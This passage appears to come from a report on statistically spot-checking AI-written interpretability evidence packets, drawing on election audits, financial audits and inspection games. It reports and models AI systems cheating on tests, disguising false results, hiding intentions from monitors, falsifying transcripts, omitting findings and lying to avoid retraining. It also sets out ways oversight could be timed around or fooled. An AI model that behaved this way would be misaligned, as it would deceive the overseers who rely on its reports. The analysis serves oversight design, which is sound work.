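| 100 | 99.8% | 97% |
| 50 | 95% | 82% |
| 10 | 46% | 29% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 3.4% |

So 590 checks are very likely to detect a widespread problem but unlikely to detect a rare one. A single false packet may not matter if it is one feature label among thousands. But some packets are decisive, meaning that the overall conclusion would fail if any one of them were false. The reviewers would miss a false decisive packet more than nine times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of including a particular packet, they would have to draw 9,500 of the 10,000, which would take 20,900 hours, about 16 times the budget. Even if they reviewed every packet, their 57% catch rate would give them only a 57% chance of detecting the false one.

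The formulas hold wherever the false packets are, provided that reviewers draw packets one at a time. If reviewers draw whole projects instead, they are much more likely to miss false packets that are concentrated in a few projects. Suppose the 10,000 packets come from 100 projects with 100 packets each, and a faulty script has made every packet in one project false. If reviewers make no mistakes, a random draw of 590 packets finds the problem 99.8% of the time, while a random draw of six whole projects, which takes about as many checks, finds it 6% of the time.

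The same effect appears in election audits. Stark (2023) estimates that an audit of a statewide contest in California would need about 70 ballot cards if officials drew them individually, but about 26,700 if they drew whole batches. Reviewing several packets from one project saves some time because the reviewer learns the code only once, but the saving would have to be very large to make up for a difference of this kind.

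### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose the reviewers check all 590 packets and find nothing false. The developer will want to know how many false packets the pile could still contain. The usual approach is to find the false-packet rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

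p ≈ 3 / n.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the false-packet rate after n clean checks is about 3/n. For 590 checks, the bound is 3/590, or 0.51%, which allows about 50 false packets among the 10,000. A developer who wanted 99% confidence would replace the 3 with 4.6 and have to allow for 78.

With imperfect reviewers the bound is 3/(ns), so halving the catch rate doubles it, just as halving the sample does. At a 57% catch rate, the bound is 3/(590 × 0.57), or 0.89%, which allows about 90 false packets. The evidence on experts' reviews was compatible with a catch rate anywhere from a third to four-fifths, which gives bounds from about 150 false packets down to about 60. The uncertainty about the catch rate therefore affects the bound more than any plausible change in the number of checks would.

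The catch rate also has to apply to the kinds of errors in the pile. Reviewers who notice most missing files but almost never think of a rival explanation might score 57% on a mixture of the two problems. If every false packet in this quarter's pile has an overlooked rival explanation as its only flaw, their catch rate is near zero and a clean sample is nearly worthless as evidence. Measuring the catch rate is a separate task from drawing the sample.

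The 95% means that if 50 or more packets were false, perfect reviewers would get a clean sample less than 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that fewer than 50 are false. Lindeman and Stark correct a similar misreading of the "risk limit" in election audits. The limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the reported winner did not win, but people take it to be the chance that the final result is wrong. To get the chance that the pile is good, one also needs to know how likely it was to be good before anyone checked, and AI agents' record of overclaiming is not very encouraging on that point.

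The true number of false packets might be zero, and a clean sample doesn't suggest that it is probably 50. But the developer has no evidence to distinguish zero from 30 or 40.

Financial auditors use this kind of calculation in discovery sampling, when they suspect something so serious that a single instance would change their plans, such as payments to employees who don't exist. They choose a rate they could not tolerate and take a sample big enough to turn up at least one case if the true rate is that high. If reviewers made no mistakes, a developer would need to check 29 packets and find none false to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% are false, and 299 to show that fewer than 1% are. For 0.1%, it would need nearly 2,600, even after adjusting for the finite number of packets. Checking them at 2.2 hours each would take more than four times the review budget.

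The developer should therefore decide how many false packets its safety case can tolerate before choosing a sample size. If the case relies on a broad pattern in thousands of packets and would still hold if 5% of them were false, 590 checks are more than enough. If ten false packets would make the case fail, a clean sample of 590 is weak support for it.

The total number of packets affects the required sample size less than people tend to expect. Lindeman and Stark calculate that officials could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 win in California, at a 10% risk limit, by reading roughly 97 of the 13.7 million ballots. Likewise, 590 clean checks limit the false-packet rate to about half a percent whether the interpreter submits 10,000 packets or a million. But half a percent of a million packets is 5,000. As interpreters produce more packets, a developer with a fixed team of reviewers can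 still claim the same limit on the rate, while the number of false packets it might be relying on grows.

### Simple, stratified and weighted draws

In a simple random draw, every packet has the same chance of selection. This design is the easiest to explain and check, and a sensible default when nobody knows which packets are most important. But reviewers spend most of their time on packets that hardly matter.

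Suppose 400 of the 10,000 packets support the claim about why the model refuses dangerous requests, and the safety case depends heavily on them. A simple draw of 590 would include only about 24 of the 400. If all 24 were sound, as many as 45 of the 400, or 11%, could still be false, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

The developer could instead divide the pile into groups (strata) and sample each separately. If reviewers checked 300 of the 400 important packets and 290 of the other 9,600, and found nothing false, the 95% bound for the important group would fall from 45 false packets to 2, while the bound for the rest would rise to about 98. Most developers would probably accept that trade. Each bound has a 5% chance of error, though, so a developer who wants to be 95% sure of both needs a higher confidence level for each.

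The developer can also stratify by kind of work. With 8,000 quick feature labels and 2,000 slow circuit claims, a simple random draw already puts 87% of the reviewers' hours into circuits, so stratifying adds little for the circuits. The main benefit is that the developer sets the number drawn from each group in advance and can report a result for each. A single combined result could hide a high failure rate among the circuit claims, because the easy labels outnumber them.

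A third design gives each packet a weight and draws packets in proportion to it. Financial auditors do this with monetary-unit sampling, in which they draw individual dollars at random and examine the invoice each dollar belongs to. A $50,000 invoice is therefore 50 times as likely to come up as a $1,000 one. A packet's weight could be a judgement of how much the overall conclusion depends on it. If a false packet has a share w of the total weight, perfect reviewers find it in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ.

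Suppose 100 packets have a weight of 50 each and the other 9,900 have a weight of 1, for a total of 14,900. In 590 draws, each heavy packet has an 86% chance of being selected and each light one a 3.9% chance, compared with 5.9% for every packet in a simple draw. The heavy packets will often come up more than once, and a repeat needs no second review, so the reviewers would open only about 470 different packets and would have time for some extra draws.

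After a clean sample of this kind, the rule of three limits the combined weight of the false packets, not their number. Here the limit is 3/590 of the total weight, or about 76 units, which could be 76 light packets or one heavy packet and 26 light ones.

Weighted sampling can miss an important packet if its weight is too low. Auditors have a similar problem even with invoices, which have amounts printed on them. Monetary-unit sampling is bad at finding amounts recorded as too small, because small amounts are unlikely to be drawn. A packet has no printed amount, so someone has to assign its weight. If the interpreter assigned the weights, or wrote the summary from which people assigned them, it could make an important packet look minor, and an interpreter that deliberately falsified packets would have a reason to. Stratified sampling has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because the developer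 still draws a known number of packets from the group it considers unimportant. In either design, the developer should fix the weights or groups before the draw and give every packet some chance of selection.

### After a reviewer finds a false packet

A clean sample from 10,000 AI-written packets may be rare. If 500 of the packets were false, reviewers who catch 57% of the false packets they check would expect to find about 17 in the sample, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in ten million. The developer therefore needs a plan for finding false packets as well as for a clean result.

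A false packet in the sample still counts as a failure after reviewers correct it, so the bound has to rise. The correction fixes one packet out of 10,000, and because the reviewers drew that packet at random, it represents others like it that they did not draw. The 3 in the rule of three applies only to a sample with no failures. With one failure, the figure is 4.74, the average number of failures at which a sample would show one or none just 5% of the time. The same calculation gives the figures for larger numbers of failures.

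| False packets found in 590 checks | Figure that replaces 3 | Upper bound, perfect reviewers | Upper bound, 57% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 50 | 90 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 80 | 140 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 110 | 190 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 180 | 310 |
| 17 | 25.5 | 430 | 760 |

These bounds are approximate numbers of packets in the whole pile. They hold if the developer fixed the sample size in advance and the failures are genuine. Experts sometimes criticise sound work, as one of Bai and colleagues' reviewers did, so a second reviewer should confirm each failure before anyone counts it.

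Checkoway, Sarwate and Shacham (2010) point out in *Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits Using Convex Optimization* that an audit that just looks for a single miscounted ballot is not resilient to error. Financial auditors deal with this through attribute sampling, which estimates how often a company's staff break a rule, such as one requiring a manager to sign every large payment. They decide how many exceptions they will accept before they choose the sample size. To show with 95% confidence that a rule fails less than 5% of the time, they need 59 items with no exceptions, or 93 with one. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of packets are false, reviewers who make no mistakes need 299 checks with no false packets, 473 with one, or 628 with two. A developer with 590 checks can therefore allow for one false packet but not two.

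Election auditors also grade errors by their effect on the result. In a contest where the winner leads by 5% of the ballots cast, Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit lets the audit stop after 96 ballots if none contains an error. If the machine gave the winner one vote too many, perhaps by misreading a stray mark, the auditors must read another 28. If it gave the winner a vote that belonged to the runner-up, they must read another 140, since a working machine should almost never do that. A developer could similarly treat a made-up result as much worse than an honest error of interpretation, though nobody has yet worked out how much extra checking each should require when found in a packet.

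Finding the cause of a false packet is often more useful than adjusting the bound. If a reviewer discovers that an agent scored only its first 20 examples, the developer can search all 10,000 notebooks for the same shortcut in an afternoon. That search may find many false packets at once, but only those with that flaw. Once the interpreter has corrected them, the pile is different from the one the reviewers sampled. To state a bound for the new version, the developer has to freeze it and draw another sample.

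The developer also needs a fallback in case the evidence never becomes good enough. Election officials can fall back on a full hand count, and the guarantee of a risk-limiting audit depends on their willingness to do one. A full review of the packets would take 22,000 hours, about 17 times the quarterly budget, so in practice the developer's fallback has to be not relying on the conclusion. It should say so before the draw, while it doesn't yet know whom the rule will inconvenience.

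### Stopping when the results look good

The bounds above hold only if the number of checks does not depend on what the reviewers find. This condition is hard to meet because reviewers see results as they go, and a manager who has just seen 299 packets pass will want to stop paying for more checks.

Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 1% of its packets are false, and its reviewers stop checking as soon as the running bound drops below 1%. They stop at 299 checks if they have found no false packets. If they have found one, they continue to 473 checks and stop there if they have found no more. Each rule alone has at most a 5% chance of passing a pile in which exactly 1% of packets are false. Using both raises that chance to 7.6%, and every further opportunity to stop raises it more.

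Starting again after each failure is worse. Suppose the reviewers correct each false packet they find, reset the count to zero, and declare success once they reach 299 sound packets in a row. If 1% of the packets are false, they will succeed within 590 checks about 19% of the time, nearly four times the error rate they think they have. With enough checks, they would succeed at any false-packet rate below 100%.

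Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, make the general point that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test, and stops when it gives the answer they want, is certain to get that answer eventually. The remedy is a test that accounts for repeated looks from the start.

The statistician Abraham Wald published a sequential test in 1945, and Lindeman and Stark use it to audit elections. If the machine count gave the winner 60% of the vote, the auditors start with a score of 1. They multiply it by 1.18 for each ballot they draw that shows a vote for the winner, and by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. If the score rises above 9.9, they stop and accept the result. If it falls below 0.011, they count every ballot by hand. Fourteen straight votes for the winner would end the audit, but it takes 120 ballots on average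 if the reported 60% is correct. In a race where the winner's reported share is 52% and correct, the average is 3,860.

The same method works for packets. Suppose the developer wants to rule out a false-packet rate of 1% or more and hopes the true rate is about 0.1%. The reviewers start with a score of 1 and draw packets at random, returning each one to the pile so the odds stay the same. For each sound packet, they multiply the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. For each false one, they multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. They may stop and accept the pile once the score reaches 20.

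This is safe because the score behaves like a gambler's money. If exactly 1% of the packets are false, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the game is fair, and if more than 1% are false, the gambler loses on average. Someone who starts with $1 and plays only fair or losing games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. It makes no difference when they choose to stop. The chance of wrongly accepting a bad pile is therefore at most 5%, however often the reviewers look at the score.

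With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 332 packets. That is 33 more than the fixed plan needs, but the reviewers can then stop, having used 730 of their 1,300 hours. One false packet cuts the score to a tenth and raises the total needed to 587 checks, just under the 590 they have time for. After two false packets, they cannot reach 20 this quarter and might as well spend the remaining hours finding the cause.

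A pile below the limit does not always pass. If ten packets are false, perfect reviewers will accept the pile within the budget about 90% of the time. If 50 are false, which is half the limit, they will accept it about 28% of the time. If reviewers catch only 57% of the false packets they open, they have to multiply both rates in the test by 0.57. They then need 583 sound packets to reach 20, and a single failure puts 20 out of reach, so the budget is barely enough for a 1% limit.

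Wald's test lets reviewers choose when to stop, but they still have to draw at random. A reviewer who finds a false packet usually wants to look at similar ones next. Zhou and colleagues developed tests that let the auditor choose each new case based on earlier results. The auditor bets that the AI system performs badly on a certain group of cases, and the stake grows or shrinks as the results come in. If no such group exists, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large gain is evidence that the system has a real weakness.

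One test of the method used a language model that extracts social information, such as whether a patient has stable housing, from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories still learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the location of the weakness in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it.

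Such a search can show that something is wrong much faster than a random sample can, but it is far less useful for showing that nothing is wrong. Because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases, the results don't give an estimate of the system's average performance or, for packets, the false-packet rate. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test of this kind can do better than chance at certifying a pass before the auditor has used up a preset budget of checks. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor failed to find a weakness. In their simulations, less capable auditors often passed systems that had one.

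Reviewers can still check packets they find suspicious, as long as they keep those checks out of the random sample. Lindeman and Stark allow election auditors to add targeted ballots to a random draw in the same way. Diverting some checks to suspicious packets weakens the random sample's bound only modestly. If the developer set aside 90 of its 590 checks for this purpose and the remaining 500 random checks came back clean, the upper bound, with perfect reviewers, would be about 60 false packets instead of about 50.

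## When the interpreter knows it will be spot-checked

The formulas for a random sample hold regardless of which packets are false, so they apply to both accidental errors and deliberate falsification. But a strategic interpreter that expects checks can change the numbers that go into the formulas by choosing which packets to falsify and how.

A developer can plan for the possibility that its interpreter will cheat without suspecting it of cheating. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, recalls that arms-control officials often criticised analysts for assuming that a state might break a treaty it had ratified. Avenhaus replied that to show that compliance is the state's best choice, an analyst has to work out what the state would get by cheating.

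### What the interpreter can and cannot influence

If the developer freezes the packets before the random draw, each one has a 5.9% chance of being spot-checked, whatever the interpreter intended. Jin and colleagues advise customers who audit cloud training to start checking only after the cloud company has committed to all its results. A customer who starts earlier reveals how often it checks, and perhaps where it prefers to look, so the company can cheat where checks seem less likely. A developer has the same problem if its reviewers open packets every week as they arrive. By week six, an interpreter might notice that the reviewers seldom look at packets about the early layers.

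The interpreter has more influence over the false-packet rate. An interpreter that deceives for a purpose has no reason to falsify packets that don't serve that purpose, and each extra false packet adds to the risk of discovery. Jin and colleagues conclude that a cheating cloud company does best by corrupting as few blocks of the computation as possible. How well a sample protects against a deception therefore depends on how many false packets the deception needs. The reviewers would very probably expose a deception that needs 100 false packets, but they have only a 50% chance of exposing one that needs 20 and a 3.4% chance if a single decisive packet is enough.

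An interpreter that knows it will be spot-checked can also lower the catch rate by disguising its mistakes. The 57% estimate came from experts who reviewed ordinary agent work containing ordinary mistakes. Experiments in 2025 found that language models can write misleading explanations of features that still score well. If reviewers recognised only 10% of the deliberately disguised packets they opened, the pile could contain about 500 such packets even if reviewers found none in a sample of 590, compared with about 90 at the 57% rate.

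Making a false packet look ordinary doesn't lower its chance of being checked under simple random sampling, because every packet is equally likely to be drawn. It does lower that chance if the developer samples important packets more often, or if reviewers spend part of their time on packets that look suspicious.

The interpreter can also reduce coverage by making packets long. If the average check took 3.3 hours instead of 2.2, coverage would fall from 5.9% to 3.9%. The draw would still be fair, but it would include fewer packets. The developer could set a time limit in advance and count any packet that reviewers cannot finish in time as a failure, though this would also penalise an honest interpreter with a complicated result.

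### The inspection game

The mathematics of checking someone who expects to be checked began with arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) studied an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests, and warned that the other side may tamper with the population being sampled. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir survey later uses of such models, including those in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

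Ticket inspection on public transport is a simple example. If the company checks everyone, all passengers pay and the checks waste money, but if it checks nobody, passengers have no reason to pay. Neither arrangement is stable, so both sides act at random in the equilibrium that Avenhaus derives. The company checks just often enough that the expected fine equals the fare, so paying and not paying cost passengers the same on average. With a €3 fare and a €60 fine, it would check 5% of them.

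Avenhaus found that Munich's figures roughly fitted this rule. But the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, when in equilibrium they should have covered all of it. One likely reason was that the checks weren't purely random, since habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check them.

The same reasoning works for a single evidence packet. Suppose the developer loses C when it checks a packet and H when it accepts a false one. The interpreter gains G if the developer accepts a false packet and loses L if reviewers expose it, both relative to submitting an honest packet. With a catch rate of s, the expected payoffs are as follows.

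| | Honest packet | False packet |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Developer: 0; interpreter: 0 | Developer: −H; interpreter: G |
| Check | Developer: −C; interpreter: 0 | Developer: −C − (1 − s)H; interpreter: (1 − s)G − sL |

If the developer checks with probability q, a false packet is worth G − qs(G + L) to the interpreter. This is zero when

q = G / [s(G + L)].

If the interpreter falsifies with probability y, a check costs C and saves ysH on average. The two are equal when

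y = C / (sH).

These two probabilities form the mixed equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Suppose the interpreter loses nine times as much when caught as it gains when a false packet gets through, and accepting a false packet costs the developer 100 times as much as a check. With a 57% catch rate, the developer then checks about 17.5% of packets and the interpreter falsifies about 1.8% of them.

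The loss L does not appear in the formula for y, so in this equilibrium a harsher penalty lets the developer check less but leaves the interpreter as dishonest as before. This happens because the developer cuts back as soon as checking is no longer worth the effort.

A developer can avoid this by committing to a rule. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces a strategy, and then keeps to it, can make legal behaviour the other side's best response. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies the same approach to a hospital that checks whether its employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. It assumes that the employees know the audit rule, on the principle that security shouldn't depend on secrecy. The developer would find it hardest to keep to the rule after several honest quarters, when every check has come back clean and checking looks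 wasteful.

Blocki and colleagues also let the hospital audit some records more than others. In the best solution, it audits tempting records more often, so that all the records it audits are equally attractive to a dishonest employee. Suppose a dishonest interpreter would gain 10 units from falsifying each of 100 of the developer's packets and 1 unit from each of the other 9,900, and the penalty for exposure is 100 units in either case. By the formula for q, the developer needs to check about 16% of the valuable packets and 1.7% of the rest, about 190 in total. Checking all packets at the higher rate would take about 1,600 checks. To check fewer, the developer must know which packets the interpreter would most like to falsify, and a strategic interpreter would try to hide that.

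In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) make a more pessimistic assumption about people who apply for benefits or credit, designing the audit for the worst outcome when several are possible. A developer should therefore set its coverage slightly above the break-even rate, because an interpreter that gains nothing either way might still falsify evidence. They also prove that an agency gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the reports. Their proof assumes many small applicants, so it may not apply when one interpreter writes all 10,000 packets.

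### How large the loss must be

The developer in the worked example cannot choose its coverage freely, because it can afford only 590 checks. It can instead ask how large the loss must be at that coverage. An interpreter that falsifies one packet loses L with probability qs and gains G otherwise, so its expected payoff is

(1 − qs)G − qsL.

Falsifying the packet does not pay if this is below zero, which means

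L / G > (1 − qs) / (qs).

Avenhaus derives an equivalent condition for a state considering breaking a treaty. With q = 0.059 and s = 0.57, qs is 0.0336, and the loss must be about 29 times the gain. The required ratio depends heavily on how well the reviewers do.

| Coverage | Catch rate | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 80% | 20 |
| 5.9% | 57% | 29 |
| 5.9% | 33% | 50 |
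| 5.9% | 10% | 170 |
| 13% | 6% | 130 |
| 100% | 57% | 0.75 |

The row with 13% coverage uses the one-hour checks and the low catch rate of the unaided reviewers in Queen and colleagues' experiment. These checks deter much less, despite the higher coverage.

A penalty of 29 times the gain is severe by human standards. Das and colleagues note that China fines companies five to ten times their illicit turnover for unlicensed exports. A fine of ten times the gain leaves an offender who is caught with a net loss of nine times the gain, so the authorities need to catch at least one offence in ten to make offending unprofitable on average. To catch one in ten with a 57% catch rate, the developer's reviewers would have to check about 1,750 packets, three times their budget.

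Deterrence also weakens when reviewers wrongly reject sound packets. If they reject 10% of the sound packets they check, and the interpreter suffers the same loss each time, honesty becomes riskier and the required ratio rises from 29 to about 35. If they reject sound packets as often as false ones, no penalty is large enough to deter the interpreter from submitting false ones.

### Whether an AI has anything to lose

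Jin and colleagues think spot-checks should strongly deter a cloud company, because a single detection permanently destroys the customer's trust. The company stands to lose future sales, but it is less clear what an AI interpreter stands to lose, or whether it weighs losses against gains at all.

Some evidence suggests that AI models behave better when they expect a check. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks. When told in one added sentence that an AI reviewer would read the full transcript, it cheated on 8 of the same tasks. It cheated on 6 when told that a person would review the work, and on 6 when told only that the session was being recorded. Its success rate on the original, solvable versions of the tasks did not fall.

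These effects are large, but they don't look much like the calculation in the inspection game. The notice about the AI reviewer mentioned no penalty. The most effective sentence was a plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests, which cut the cheating to 1 task in 60. Ghosh also offered Sonnet a channel that the instructions falsely described as unrecorded, and none of the four remaining cases of cheating moved there. A model calculating its risk of exposure might have used that channel, though four is a very small number. Perhaps the model mostly took the sentences as reminders of what its user wanted. An interpreter with a different aim might not respond to such a reminder.

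Models can respond to incentives when someone spells them out. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose how to report the factors behind an answer. When a table showed the expected payoff of each choice, they overwhelmingly left factors out if the chance of an audit rose with what they reported, and overwhelmingly told the truth if audits were independent of the report. They told the truth much less often when they had to work out the best choice from a description of the rule. This is another reason for the developer not to let the interpreter's own account of a packet decide whether anyone checks it.

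Other experiments found weak or uneven effects. In an exploratory analysis, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that a cue of being watched reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97% to 75% of episodes but had no clear effect on a DeepSeek or a Qwen model. A threat of shutdown had no effect across the three models, which cheated 67% of the time with the threat and 68% without it. Repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate to 86%, so a developer that repeatedly rejects false packets might get more of them.

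Punishment can fail in other settings too. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares people and language models in a game where each player decides how much to contribute to a group. When players could punish one another, people contributed about 12 more tokens (the game's currency) in the final round, while the models contributed slightly less. None of these experiments involved an interpreter with a strong reason to deceive, so they leave open whether such an interpreter would respond to a penalty.

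A developer could penalize the interpreter by rejecting all of its work for the quarter. This is a loss to the interpreter only if its goals include having the work accepted, and the developer would also lose thousands of useful packets. Blocki and colleagues include this kind of harm to the punisher in their model, because heavy fines may make a hospital a fearful and less productive place to work. The penalty is a weaker deterrent if the interpreter predicts that the developer will be unwilling to lose that much useful work.

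Even the threat of retraining, which could change the interpreter's goals, doesn't deter lying if honesty also leads to retraining. Suppose the interpreter falsifies a packet to protect a hidden goal that it shares with the model it is studying. The developer will retrain both models if the interpreter reports the goal honestly or if reviewers catch it lying. Being caught leaves the interpreter no worse off than honesty would, so L is zero and lying is its better option at any coverage short of certain detection. To deter it, the developer would have to treat an interpreter that reports a problem better than one that hides it.

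How often the interpreter falsifies packets also matters. One that falsified a single packet every quarter would have about a 50% chance of being exposed within five years, and if it valued its future work, it might not take the risk. But an interpreter that needs only one false packet to get a dangerous model approved may have to take the risk only once. Losing future work is also a weak deterrent if the developer plans to replace the interpreter next quarter. In either case, years of clean samples are poor evidence of what the interpreter would do in a quarter when lying would benefit it.

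von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends Dresher's model to repeated violations. The violator can see each inspection as it happens, so it knows how many are left. Suppose there are two weeks and one inspection, and a violation wins one point if it succeeds and loses one if the inspector catches it. The inspector should visit in the first week with probability one-third and otherwise wait, because a visit in week one leaves week two unguarded. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules while inspections remain and breaks them once they have run out. Reviewers who use up their 590 checks in week ten, where the interpreter can see it, would leave the last three weeks open. Drawing the whole sample after the quarter ends avoids this.

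### When penalties teach concealment

A penalty can also work through training, by making a behaviour less rewarding, even if the model never thinks about being caught. Hochberg (2026) argues in *Fixed or just hidden?* that this may produce better concealment instead of honesty. In Hochberg's mathematical model, an AI agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way, or report that it cannot solve a task. Developers withhold the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. This can restore honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the agent turns to concealed cheating if concealment reduces its reward by less than the penalty would and still leaves it better off than honest work would.

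Adding a fine makes concealment more valuable. Hochberg shows that concealed cheating beats open cheating when

(1 + φ)(d_O − d_K) > c,

where φ is the fine as a multiple of the reward, d_O and d_K are the chances of detecting open and concealed cheating, and c is the cost of concealment. Suppose reviewers recognise 57% of the openly false packets they check but only 10% of the disguised ones. At 5.9% coverage, the difference in detection is 0.059 × 0.47, or about 2.8 percentage points. Without a fine, disguising a packet is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2.8% of the reward. With the fine of 29 times the reward that deterrence seemed to need, it is worthwhile at up to 83%. And the interpreter would then be submitting disguised packets, which take a loss of about 170 times the gain to deter.

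Hochberg's result comes from a simplified model, but an earlier experiment that Hochberg describes provides evidence for the mechanism. Researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions. OpenAI cites this risk as its reason for not changing training rewards when its misalignment monitors flag a sample.

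Expecting an audit can also prompt concealment without any such training. During OpenAI's July 2026 security incident, agents that wrongly believed a scorer would audit their transcripts looked for ways to falsify the record. They disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. However, OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Hochberg notes that the incident does not show that training had selected for concealment.

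The alternatives in Hochberg's model are to remove the reward for cheating, even when it goes undetected, or to reward honest reports of failure. A developer could give an interpreter as much credit for a well-documented "no clear mechanism found" as for a neat circuit. The developer would have to check some of these reports too, since an interpreter could otherwise earn credit by giving up early. But equal credit would at least reduce the incentive to invent a result when the experiments don't produce one.

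### Typical packets and decisive packets

Even if penalties deter nothing, a sample can still support conclusions about typical packets, such as "At most 1% of the packets are false." That can be true when a few packets are false, and in a pile of 10,000 it is wrong only if more than 100 are false, which gives reviewers many chances to find one. A sample gives less support to a universal conclusion such as "The model has no hidden goal," which may depend on every decisive packet being true.

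Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that 100 packets are false and a 90% chance that none are. If it uses its whole review budget on 590 checks with a 57% catch rate and finds nothing, the 10% falls to about 0.4%. Suppose instead that the developer is concerned about a 10% chance that the interpreter has falsified one decisive packet. The same clean sample reduces that chance only to 9.7%.

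Disguise also weakens the first conclusion, about typical packets. If checkers caught 10% of disguised false packets, a clean sample would reduce the chance that there are 100 false packets from 10% to only about 6%. So if the interpreter is strategic, the developer can rely on a sample to judge typical packets only as far as they can trust the catch rate for disguised ones.

If the developer can list the decisive packets in advance, it should check all of them. Fifty such packets would take 110 hours at the usual 2.2 hours each, leaving 1,190 hours for a random sample of the rest. With full coverage and a 57% catch rate, the loss needed to deter falsification drops from 29 times the gain to 0.75 times. Reviewers would still miss some false packets. The list also has to be right, so people should draw it up from the structure of the safety case.

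The list may be impossible to complete for a claim such as "no hidden goal exists". A safety case might contain 50 packets, each reporting that one place in the model shows no sign of a hidden goal. All 50 reports could be true even if a hidden goal depends on a mechanism somewhere else in the model.

### Evidence the interpreter leaves out

An interpreter can mislead reviewers by omitting findings, even if every packet it submits is accurate. Suppose it finds a group of features that makes the model behave differently when a certain phrase appears, but leaves this out of the 10,000 packets it submits. Reviewers could check every packet without making a mistake and still not learn about the phrase.

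Omission can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an interpreter tests 20 versions of a worthless hypothesis, each with a 5% chance of a good result by luck. It has a 64% chance of getting at least one good result. If it submits only that result, a reviewer who reruns the code on the same data will get the reported numbers but won't see the failures that would have changed their mind.

Records that the interpreter doesn't control, such as the job log, can reveal missing work. Ghosh demonstrated their value by having a script edit an agent's transcript. One edit hid two of the agent's actions from a simple program standing in for a reviewer, but a signed log outside the agent's reach still contained them. In a separate pilot of 40 runs, Sonnet never altered its transcript, so the demonstration shows only that an agent could hide actions this way.

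Asking the interpreter to report what it did also helps. Ghosh's agents cheated 55 times in the main experiment and disclosed all 55 cheats when a final prompt asked for a report to the user. While working, Sonnet and the larger Opus 5.5 had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. A developer could require every packet to list the experiments that the interpreter ran but left out. That should catch many careless omissions, though an interpreter that was deliberately hiding an experiment could leave it off the list too.

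A stronger approach is to sample from a list that the interpreter did not write. The developer could list the parts of the model that need investigation, require a packet for each one even if the interpreter finds nothing, and treat a missing packet as a failure. Reviewers could then pick parts at random and investigate them from scratch before reading the interpreter's packets. If the interpreter had deliberately left something out of its packet for one of 10,000 parts, reviewers who investigated 590 parts would have a 5.9% chance of including that one, so they could at least discover the omission. However, investigating a part from scratch would probably take much longer than checking a finished packet, and a mechanism spread across many parts might not show up in any one of them.

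Redactions by AI companies create a similar problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic fully redacted an incident that Claude judged to be among the most informative about model alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. An outside reviewer who sees the full material can partly make up for such gaps by saying whether they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. This tells readers something about the redacted material METR saw, but it cannot cover evidence that nobody showed METR.

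## Making one human check cover more of the evidence

Checking every decisive packet and a sample of the rest uses reviewers' time better than choosing packets purely at random, but the developer first has to know which packets are decisive.

### Mapping what the conclusion depends on

To find the decisive packets, someone has to draw a dependency map. They start from the conclusion and write down what must be true for it to hold, then do the same for each of those statements until every branch ends in packets. For each packet, they ask whether the conclusion would still hold if that packet were false. When two packets independently support the same step, neither is decisive alone, but the step fails if both are false, so the map should show them as a pair.

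Suppose the map contains 40 decisive packets. Checking all of them takes 40 × 2.2 = 88 hours, which leaves 1,212 hours for 550 random checks among the remaining 9,960 packets. If the random checks find no false packets and the reviewers make no mistakes, the upper bound on false packets rises only from about 50, with the original 590 checks, to about 54. The chance of exposing a false decisive packet rises from 3.4% to 57%, the reviewers' catch rate.

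That chance is still low for a packet that could invalidate the safety case. A second reviewer working independently would raise it to 1 − 0.43², or 82%, and a third would raise it to 92%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors. Assigning three reviewers to every decisive packet would still leave time for 470 random checks.

A map can also show what many packets have in common. If 3,000 packets use the same script for activation patching, a reviewer who spends a day checking that script rules out one source of error in all of them.

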